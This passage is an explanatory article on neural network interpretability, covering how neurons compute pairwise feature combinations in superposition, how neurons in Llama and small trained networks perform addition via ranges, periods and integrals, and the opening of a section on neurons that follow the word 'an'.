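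Gemma 4 26B-A4B does better than the other models without a transcoder. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects 8 of them for each token. The 128 experts have 90,112 neurons in total, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, which leaves more room for specialised neurons. The router may also help, because a neuron can contribute only when its expert is selected, and this could exclude many unrelated phrases before the neuron's own weights matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary, and four out of five phrases still failed the check.

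## Many pairwise combinations computed by shared neurons

A set of m yes-or-no features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 features and about 500 billion for a million. A network with a separate "both" neuron for every pair would soon need too many neurons as features are added. The phrase neurons in Pythia avoid this because each responds to many word pairs. Hänni and colleagues showed that relatively few neurons can compute the AND of every pair at once, a task they call universal AND, if only a few features are present at a time.

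### Reading a pair from several neurons

In this construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with weight 1 on each and a bias of −1. It therefore fires when any two or more features in its subset are present. To detect a particular pair, the next layer averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

We can show how this works with seven features, a to g, and seven neurons whose subsets we choose by hand. Each neuron below reads four features, and each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly two neurons' subsets.

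| Neuron | Features it reads | Output with a and b present | Output with a, b and c present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, f, g | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | b, c, f, g | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | b, c, d, e | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | a, c, e, g | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | a, c, d, f | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | a, b, e, f | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | a, b, d, g | 1 | 1 |

When a and b are present, the reading for their pair is the average of neurons 6 and 7, which is 1. The pair of a and d belongs to neurons 5 and 7, so its reading is 0.5. Of the 20 absent pairs, ten have a reading of 0.5 and ten have a reading of 0. The subsets are symmetrical, so the same is true for any two features, and a single feature activates no neuron. A threshold of 0.75 therefore gives the right answer for all 21 pairs as long as at most two features are present.

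The method fails when a, b and c are all present. Fifteen pairs then have a reading of 1, but only three of them are present, and no threshold can separate those three from the other twelve.

More neurons per pair make the readings more reliable. Suppose 10,000 neurons share 1,000 features, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 0.05. A neuron then reads about 50 features, which form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has about 25 neurons to average over. The expected readings for the pair of a and b are:

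| Features present | Average reading for a and b |
|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a, b and one other | 1.05 |
| a and one other | 0.05 |
| two others | 0.0025 |
| a and 20 others | 1 |

Each additional feature is in about 5% of the pair's neurons, so it adds about 0.05 to the reading when a is present. With 20 additional features, the reading is as high as for a true pair. Individual pairs vary around these averages because by chance some have fewer neurons or more overlap.

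The probability of 0.05 is a compromise, because a higher probability gives each pair more neurons but also puts more unrelated features in each neuron's subset. With d neurons and a probability of 1/√d, a pair would have only one neuron on average. Hänni and colleagues use (log m)²/√d, which is just high enough that every pair reliably gets enough neurons. The method extends to combinations of n features with a bias of −(n − 1), but the subsets then have to be denser.

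### How many neurons the construction needs

Hänni and colleagues require a fixed weighted sum of the activations for each pair to be within a small error ε of 1 when the pair is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. This must hold for every input with at most s features present. A weaker standard, requiring only that some threshold separate the two cases, would allow values arbitrarily close to the threshold on either side. Hänni and colleagues show that a further layer may be unable to combine such features.

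The paper's summary gives the required width as about m^(2/3) neurons, leaving out logarithmic factors. Its theorems give different widths for different settings:

| Setting | Neurons, without logarithmic factors | For a million features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | m²/2 | 500 billion |
| One shared layer, input features in superposition | √m | 1,000 |
| Many shared layers | m^(2/3) × s² | 10,000 × s² |

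If each input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons a single layer needs grows only as a power of log m. The single-layer theorems assume that s stays fixed as m grows.

The logarithmic factors are too large to ignore in practice. For separate input coordinates, the proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that (log m)⁸ alone is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. With an error of ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The formula describes how the number of neurons grows for very large m, and the constants in the proof may be much larger than necessary, so it is of little use for estimating how many neurons a layer of ordinary size needs.

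A network with many layers needs more neurons because small errors can build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that correct errors by rounding. The basic rounding function is 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)), which turns anything below 1/3 into 0 and anything between 2/3 and 1 into 1. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep networks as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so the m^(2/3) result is less secure than the single-layer ones. Hänni and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output, and they consider this weak evidence that real networks correct errors too.

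### The minimum number of neurons

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit ask how few neurons could be enough. They consider a network design that can compute any ordered list of P pairs, depending on how its weights are set. The same P pairs can be listed in P! orders, and each order requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(P!) bits for almost all of the orders. This bound grows like P log P, and it still holds up to a constant factor if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs.

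For all P = 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, log₂(P!) is about 8.7 million bits. A weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² weights, so a network with one such matrix and one bit per weight would need at least about 2,960 neurons per layer. With 16 bits per weight, about 740 would be enough to hold the information. In general, for a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, n must grow at least as fast as √(P log P). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

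A network with one feature per neuron computes only n features with n neurons, far fewer than the bound allows. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to the bound, computing exact answers with about √P log P neurons. But it assumes that at most two features are present. Allowing up to v features multiplies the width by about v × 2^v × log m, and for v = 10 the first two factors alone come to 10,240.

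Sharing neurons reduces the number of neurons needed, but it can't make the description of the computation much shorter. The bound on bits applies whether or not neurons are shared, and a network with one neuron per pair is already close to it. Each neuron's weights only have to specify which of the 499,500 pairs it detects, which takes about 19 bits, so the whole network takes about 9.5 million bits, 8% above the minimum. Sharing puts nearly the same description into fewer neurons with many more connections each, which is partly why the weights of such neurons are so hard to read.

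Hänni and colleagues' single-layer widths are smaller than this minimum, but the results don't conflict. Shi and colleagues explain that universal AND is one fixed task, while the lower bound applies to a design that must be able to perform any task from a large family. The width in Hänni and colleagues' theorems also excludes the weights that read off each pair.

A layer of n neurons can represent exponentially many features in superposition, and before this work, nothing had ruled out computing that many too. But computing features is harder than representing them, and some functions can't be computed in superposition at all. If one feature is an input to half of a long list of "either" gates, then half of the outputs are active whenever that feature is present, which is too many to represent in superposition.

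### Several neurons that compute the same pair

None of these proofs show that training finds such a solution. Adler and colleagues looked for one in small trained networks and proposed a scheme called feature channel coding. In this scheme, each combination has a code, a set of neurons that each act as a "both" gate for it. Both input features have positive weights on exactly those neurons.

In their example, neurons 4 and 10 both compute the AND of x3 and x6. Suppose another pair, x7 and x9, uses neurons 4 and 12, so that neuron 4 is in both codes. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

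| Features present | Neuron 4 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 12 | Average for x3 and x6 | Average for x7 and x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and x6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x7 and x9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 and x7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neuron 4 can't distinguish these cases, but neurons 10 and 12 can. The codes work as long as any two share few neurons. Unlike the random subsets, they cover only the pairs the network needs, so training can arrange them to reduce overlap.

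This study includes the network described earlier, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, in which one neuron responded to four target pairs. Adler and colleagues found that shared codes appeared in the weights much more often than expected by chance, and that they formed gradually during training. As they added pairs to the task, accuracy eventually broke down. They attribute this to a limit on how many codes fit into a given number of neurons, and found no sign that the networks had an alternative strategy.

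Most of these networks had one hidden layer and a single output, which indicated whether any of the target pairs was present. A network can produce this output without identifying which pair is present, so the evidence that it computes the pairs separately comes from the pattern of its weights. The researchers could interpret this pattern because they knew the formula the network had learned. They report only preliminary results for networks with several outputs. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later version of the study, again fully explains several small networks from their weights alone.

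### A trained circuit with four classes of neurons

Networks trained on universal AND itself can find quite a different solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 inputs, typically 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout for every pair of inputs. Each example had three features present, so only three of the 4,950 pairs had both features present. To prevent the network from doing well by always outputting "absent", Newgas weighted the loss so that three groups of pairs counted equally: those with neither feature present, those with one and those with both.

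After training, each neuron's weights had only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, and about three quarters of them had the higher value. The two values showed no visible pattern across inputs. Every neuron had a nonzero weight for every input, whereas most weights in Hänni and colleagues' construction are zero.

For any given pair, the neurons form four classes. Class A has a weight of 0.1 on both features and class C has −0.25 on both. Class B1 has 0.1 on the first feature and −0.25 on the second, and class B2 has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their outputs are:

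| Class | Neither feature | First only | Second only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND, but no class computes AND. Class A is always active, and its output increases with each feature. B1 fires whenever the second feature is absent, B2 fires whenever the first is absent, and C fires only when both are absent.

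The zeros in the last row come from matching weights. When only the second feature is present, the outputs of A and B2 cancel because both have the same weight on it, and B1 and C cancel for the same reason. This still works on average when other features are present. A third feature adds 0.1 to about three quarters of the neurons in each class and subtracts 0.25 from the rest. With both features of the pair present, class A's average output is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2625, and the other classes still output zero. The total is 1.05 instead of 1, and it stays at zero in the other three cases.

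These averages are only approximate in a real layer. With 1,000 neurons, class A has about 562, B1 and B2 have about 188 each, and C has about 62. The readout has to give each class C neuron more weight because there are so few of them, which makes their random variation matter more. (The paper prints the share of class C as p(1 − p), where p is the share of higher weights. It should be (1 − p)², since the shares otherwise don't add up to one.)

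A neuron's class depends on the pair. If it has 75 higher weights and 25 lower ones, it is in class A for 2,775 pairs, in B1 or B2 for 1,875 and in class C for 300. It contributes to all 4,950 outputs, so no short list covers the combinations it detects. Other readouts from the same neurons compute other functions. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C gives "exactly one of two", which no single ReLU neuron can compute.

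Newgas found that the network used the shared circuit even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own. He attributes this to averaging over all neurons, which reduces noise, and to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation widely. He estimates that the error variance of the dense circuit grows like s²/d, where s is the number of features present and d the number of neurons. For small s, this is lower than his estimate for the sparse construction, although he acknowledges that the argument uses approximations he hasn't proved. With ten or more features present, the networks began to tend towards cruder solutions, such as outputting roughly 0.4 for each feature of the pair that was present.

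### Random neurons can do much of this too

Training may contribute little to this result. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias also makes every pair readable. For a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs.

If all weights are 1 or −1, this is the same combination of four classes. With both features present, class A outputs 2 and the others output 0, so A + C − B1 − B2 is 2. With only the first feature present, A and B1 both output 1 and cancel. Half of the combination therefore equals the AND of the two features, even though nobody trained these neurons to detect anything.

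When Newgas trained only the readout on a random first layer, he found a similar readout pattern. The two-valued weights reduced the loss by only a constant factor. He therefore suggests another interpretation, that any Boolean function of a few sparse features can be read approximately from a layer that represents them in sufficiently random directions.

This makes a successful probe in a language model harder to interpret. A probe might detect "in French and mentions a dog" because random mixing makes the combination readable, even if no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues raise the same concern about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

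### The dispute over compressed computation

A simpler test is to train a network to compute more functions than it has neurons and see how many it learns. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs, which could be positive or negative but were usually zero. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which uses each neuron to compute one output exactly and ignores the other 50 inputs. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation.

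Bhagat and colleagues disputed that conclusion, according to a survey by Shi and colleagues. The network also had a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons, and a random embedding in which the input directions overlapped slightly. Bhagat and colleagues showed that these two parts changed the task, so that the neurons in effect had to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. A network can reduce its loss by reproducing some of Mx without computing any more ReLUs. When the researchers set M to zero, the network no longer did better than the obvious solution, even if they started from a network trained with mixing.

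This is good evidence that the original result depended on the mixing. However, the published curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully explain how the network used M. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both papers, so the dispute is partly a correction of his own work.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Under the usual squared error (L²), the network still learned only half of the 100 functions. Under L⁴ loss, which averages the fourth power of the errors, it learned all of them about equally well.

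The exponent affects which solution has the lower loss. Suppose one solution has no error on 50 outputs and an error of 1 on the other 50, while another has an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 for the first solution and 64 for the second, so L² favours ignoring half of the outputs. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so L⁴ favours spreading the error over all 100. In the experiment, every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, produced evenly spread errors.

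The L⁴ network assigned each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. An input's weights averaged 0.34 on the neurons in its code and −0.02 on the others. To test whether the code identifies the input, the researchers placed the activations produced by one input on the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. This supports the explanation much more directly than a low loss does, since it shows that the output depends on which neurons are active.

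The codes resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their network is probably an example of that kind of sharing. But the network computes a separate function of each input, not combinations of features. Its outputs are about 19% too small, which reduces the interference that an active input causes in the other outputs. The researchers mention that Gibson independently found similar codes in networks that had to identify which inputs were active, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one task.

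Given the codes, three numbers describe most of the L⁴ network: one weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network rebuilt from these has 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half of the inputs. Codes designed by hand to overlap as little as possible do about equally well, so which neurons are assigned to each input hardly matters. The remaining gap in loss comes from variation in individual weights. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of that variation. The researchers have not fully explained the rest.

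## Addition neurons that respond to ranges and to periods

Arithmetic makes it easy to check what a neuron responds to because researchers can list all the inputs. There are about 90,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and plotting a neuron's activation for each shows whether the neuron responds to even numbers, to results between 150 and 180, or to no pattern with a simple name. Three studies of such neurons described them differently, as separate detectors of simple patterns, as small groups that each handle one period of the number system, and as sample points of an integral.

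### Neurons that match simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations, and used activation patching to find which components matter for the answer. This involved running the model on one prompt, replacing one component's activation with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

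In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of this behaviour for any one operation. Many of these neurons matched a recognisable pattern:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
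| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digits | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of matching answers. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often write information that later layers can use.

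Weak detectors can together single out one answer. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", a neuron in layer 24 that fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 promotes the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Suppose three other, hypothetical neurons promote numbers that end in 8, even numbers, and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 is the only number that all four neurons would promote.

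| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Even | Remainder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among the numbers below 1,000, only 158 matches all four patterns, while 39 others match three. If each match adds 1 to an answer's score and the model chooses among these thousand numbers, 158 is the most likely answer but has a probability of only about 1.4%. If each match adds 5, the probability is about 79%.

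A ReLU neuron that reads only the difference between the two numbers can't detect this range, because it would also fire for everything above 180. Llama's gated neurons can detect it with a gate reading of (difference − 150) and an up reading of (180 − difference), which make the activation clearly positive only within the range. Above 180 the activation is negative, so the neuron would suppress the answers it promotes within the range. A model without gates, such as Pythia, needs inputs that carry information beyond the numbers' size. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama's first layer that provide such information, including one that fires for numbers above 100 and one that fires for numbers ending in 8.

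### How well do the patterns explain the answers?

To match neurons to patterns, Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that fit a pattern with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer's score. They accepted a match if the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one pattern.

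This test is much stricter for some patterns than for others. Half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron with random activations would overlap about 50% with that pattern. But for a narrow range of results, an overlap of 60% is far above chance.

The ablations are stronger evidence. When the researchers set all neurons of one pattern to zero, accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other prompts. They also removed neurons whose patterns matched each prompt, which reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested.

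Llama's mistakes do not seem to come from a lack of matching neurons, since prompts it answered incorrectly had more of them on average than prompts it answered correctly. But on the incorrectly answered prompts, these neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less, either because some failed to fire or because their output weights favoured the correct answer too weakly.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers. They also acknowledge that people defined the categories, so the method can find only patterns that someone thought of.

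### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, hours, months and weekdays

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) started from questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B seems to answer this by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. They had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months.

The addition was located with distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions in the residual stream (here up to 16) that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. Copying only the part of the vector along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer predictably. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

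Replacing the starting point or the number of steps in this way just before the layer 18 MLP worked at least 93% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after the MLP, replacing the starting month worked much less often, but replacing the result worked. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. Copying the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt usually made the model answer 14 or, strangely, 114.

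To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies along the directions that carry the result:

write score = length of the part along these directions / full length.

A random vector in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would score about 0.06 for 16 directions. For addition, 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of the layer) scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold selected 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the hours neurons were among the 28 addition neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) later recovered 17 of those 28 with an automatic method that needs less computation.

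### One group of neurons for each period

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall regularly as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a period T, we can place each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T share a point. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the directions for these circles and showed that a neuron with a given period also writes to the circle with that period. The model uses the same periods, which suit decimal numbers, for months and weekdays, even though these have cycles of 12 and 7.

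For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. Its angle is 0° on the circle with period 2, 144° with period 5, 72° with period 10 and 36° with period 20. Each neuron adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, and the vectors for each period sum to one that points roughly at the right angle. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive on this prompt. The other four periods can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, because the two differ by 20, a multiple of all four, so something else in the model must help distinguish them.

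Gated neurons are well suited to computing these angles. If the two numbers have angles A and B, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

A neuron can multiply two numbers by reading one with its gate vector and the other with its up vector. SiLU removes most of the negative gate readings, but adding a second neuron with both input vectors reversed restores what is lost, because SiLU(g)u + SiLU(−g)(−u) = gu. Four neurons, two for each product, can therefore compute cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B exactly.

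Feucht and colleagues found that 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs in roughly this way when the task is adding hours. For example, the gate of neuron 8887 is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up reading responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron therefore detects combinations such as "six hours after 15:00". The other 11 neurons read both numbers with both vectors, as all 28 do for ordinary addition.

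It may seem wasteful to use small periods when a circle with period 100 already has a different point for every number from 0 to 99. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart. If each circle adds the cosine of the angle between a possible answer and the correct sum to the answer's score, we get:

| Distance from the correct sum | Period 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
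| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Neurons with period 2 do the most to rule out the numbers next to the correct answer. Llama has two of these neurons, one that fires when an even and an odd number are added and one that fires only when both are even. Their output vectors point almost the same way along the result directions, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so they have opposite effects. When Feucht and colleagues set both neurons to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

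The last row may also explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100 evenly, so the two numbers fall at the same point on each circle.

### Removing the neurons and reversing their signs

Feucht and colleagues ran three tests on the 28 neurons. They set all other neurons in layer 18 to zero, set only the 28 to zero, or reversed the signs of the 28 activations. The other layers remained intact. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent:

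| Task | Amount added | Unchanged | Only the 28 | 28 set to zero | 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 1–7 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Weekdays | 8–14 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 1–12 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Months | 13–24 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours | First 24 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Hours | Up to 48 | 69.2 | 51.7 | 29.8 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
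| Addition | 1–100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Keeping only the 28 neurons in the layer preserves most of the accuracy on every task, and removing them lowers accuracy far more than removing all the others. But the model still gets 24% of additions right without them, so it doesn't add with these neurons alone. When only the 28 remained, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspected that their threshold had missed some neurons with long periods.

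Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons because it makes them promote wrong answers. Each arrow then points to the opposite side of its circle, which corresponds to a sum that is off by 1 for period 2, 5 for period 10 and 10 for period 20, so the groups don't all promote the same wrong answer.

The results were mostly similar when the researchers rephrased the questions. One exception was a question about the time of a flight, which the model answered correctly 39.5% of the time with the layer intact, 20.3% with only the 28 neurons left in the layer, and 23.0% with only those neurons removed. The 28 neurons were therefore not enough to preserve the layer's contribution on this question.

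The account has other gaps. The sums recovered from weekday questions were consistently four higher than expected if Monday counts as 1, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They could steer the answer by changing a number's position on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times larger. In a companion article, *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

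### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Many of the 28 Llama neurons have a fairly simple description, such as "both numbers are even". In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a small network whose neurons can be understood only as a group. The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 should give 11.

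Most neurons in this network respond mainly to one frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59. A number a then has the angle ka, and each neuron has its own phase φ, an offset added to that angle. The attention layer averages the two inputs, so apart from a constant scale the neuron's pre-activation is

½(cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)) = cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron with frequency k, so we can ignore it for now. The neuron's effect on the score of a possible answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The researchers found that this doubling of the phase held almost exactly in the trained weights.

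If many neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, the sum of their effects approximates an integral:

I = ∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ, from −π to π.

To solve it, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which equals

cos 2θ cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ sin(k(a + b − c)).

The ReLU leaves only the part where cos θ is positive, from −π/2 to π/2. This part is symmetric around zero, so the term with sin 2θ cancels. What remains is

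I = cos(k(a + b − c)) ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, from −π/2 to π/2.

Since cos θ cos 2θ = (cos θ + cos 3θ)/2, the remaining integral is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3. Therefore

I = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron provides one sample of the function inside the integral, like one rectangle under a curve.

A made-up group of five neurons already comes close. Suppose the angle k(a + b) is 0°, so the correct answer also has an angle of 0°. The last column is the sum of the effects multiplied by 2π/5, the spacing between phases.

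| Phase φ | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° | Estimate of the integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | |
| Effect on the correct answer | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
| Effect on an answer at 90° | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Effect on an answer at 180° | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.63 |

The exact values are 0.67, 0 and −0.67. Two of the three active neurons lower the score of the correct answer, but the sum is still right. A researcher who expected every active neuron to promote a matching answer would misinterpret those two.

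One frequency alone can't reliably identify the answer. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. With only frequency 12, an answer off by 5 would get 99% of the correct answer's score, because 5 × 12 = 60, which is almost exactly one full turn of 59. The same answer would get only 21% if all four frequencies were weighted equally.

### How closely does the network follow the integral?

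In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3–5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to prove an upper limit on this error without trying every input. The limit was 48–70%, much higher than the measured error, but any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the computation.

They then trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. Within those networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The integral therefore describes most of the trained networks well.

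The factor we set aside, cos(k(a − b)/2), is near zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then at the centre, and all neurons with that frequency receive almost no input. The integral alone would make the answer's score proportional to |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)). That formula explained 86% of the variation in the network's scores, but cos(k(a + b − c)) without the extra factor explained 98%.

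Each neuron also has a weaker second frequency, usually twice the first, which accounts for the difference. It adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)), which favours the correct answer exactly when the main term is close to zero. Describing each neuron only by its main frequency therefore leaves out a small component that the network needs for difficult inputs.

Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) argued in an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, that this overturns the idea of neurons as switches that test for features. Their poster lists the weights of one group of neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are two input coordinates. These numbers don't suggest a feature, and they make sense only once the neurons in the group are sorted by phase.

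### Which findings conflict?

The remainder detectors of Nikankin and colleagues and the periodic neurons of Feucht and colleagues could easily be the same neurons. A neuron with period 10 that fires most strongly for sums ending in 2 would also pass the test for "the result ends in 2". But that label leaves out the neuron's weaker responses to other sums. If the activation follows a cosine, it still reaches 81% of its maximum for sums ending in 1 or 3.

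Range detectors are harder to explain as periodic neurons. A neuron with period 100 that fires for results between 150 and 180 would also fire between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. In subtractions with numbers up to 300, only about a third of its strongest activations would be for results between 150 and 180, too few to pass the 60% test. This supports Nikankin and colleagues' view that periodic features are only part of how models do arithmetic.

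The counts of 3,200 and 28 neurons are compatible, because the first covers 16 layers and the second comes from a test on a single layer that left the other layers working. Around 45% of the important neurons were specific to one operation, but this matters little here because problems about hours, months and weekdays all require addition.

The two accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons work independently. Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules whose effects add up, whereas Feucht and colleagues describe groups whose outputs must combine to point at the correct angle. Removing all neurons with the same pattern can't distinguish these views, because it may remove a whole coordinated group. A better test would remove one neuron from a group and check whether the model's answer shifts towards the sum indicated by the remaining neurons' combined output.

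Yip and colleagues' network shows that neurons can depend on one another completely, but it had one task and far more neurons per frequency than Llama has per period. The spacing of the phases suggests about 116 neurons for the frequency 12, compared with six for period 5 in Llama's layer 18. Llama's neurons also multiply two readings, which the small network's ReLU neurons can't do, so the small network's result doesn't show that Llama computes an integral. Neuron 8887 depends only partly on other neurons. It detects a combination of two remainders that a person can describe, but the model needs the other period-5 neurons to turn that combination into a sum.

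## Six neurons that follow the word "an"

English puts "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so a language model that writes one token at a time has to choose the article before it writes the word that determines the choice. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that strongly promotes "an". Researchers at Goodfire later found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel once the model has read "an". Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, but removing all six ruins most of the model's predictions after "an".

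### A neuron that promotes "an"

Miller and Neo first needed a text after which GPT-2 Large would predict "an", which was surprisingly hard to find. In about ten million tokens of varied text, "an" occurred 12,000 times, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. They chose a text in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree, ending just before the article for the second fruit. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced the apple tree with a lemon tree, it predicted "a".

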